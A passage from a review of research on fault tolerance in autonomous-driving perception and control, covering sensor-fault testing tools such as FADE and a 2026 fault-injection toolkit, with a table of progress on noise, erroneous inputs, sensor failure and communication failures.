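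The objection is strongest for a modular vehicle, where engineers can test the perception software separately and a reliable planner uses its output. It is weaker for an end-to-end policy, whose steering may depend on features that no detection score measures. Ceccarelli and Secci found that the same kinds of camera fault ranked differently by their effect on object detectors and on a driving policy. Image benchmarks also leave out wrong speed readings and lost radio messages, which never pass through the vision network. So robust perception would reduce the risk considerably, but a controller with a good perception score would still need a driving test.

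### What has changed by late 2026

Tools for testing sensor faults are much better than in 2019. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents FADE, which automatically searches for sensor faults that make a driving system break safety rules. FADE distinguishes damage to the sensor itself from outside causes such as dirt. It also checks that the fault caused the violation, because some violations would have happened without the fault.

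The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues, published in November 2026, contains 94 fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four severity levels, and a tester can schedule faults in repeatable bursts. The toolkit labels every damaged frame, which would help researchers train and compare fault detectors. So far, Possenti and colleagues have shown only examples of damaged recordings, not how the faults affect a car's driving.

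Progress has been uneven across the faults that Kuutti and colleagues named:

| Fault named in 2019 | Main progress | Where evidence is thin or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise | Tests on recordings, in simulators and on a full-size car | Comparable results across policies |
| Erroneous sensor inputs | Closed-loop tests with blur, dirt, darkness and missing laser returns | Frozen images and slow drift in closed-loop driving |
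| Sensor failure | Sensor dropout training and simulated drives with blank images | A full-size car that loses a camera or lidar while a learned controller drives |
| Communication failures | Learned platoon controllers that account for delay and loss | Results at stated loss rates and for long interruptions |

Radar has received less attention than cameras and lidar, even in perception research. Possenti and colleagues compare nine earlier surveys, benchmarks and tools, only two of which cover radar. Both are surveys, so neither provides software for injecting radar faults. This gap matters for the small learned car-following controllers, which often rely on radar.
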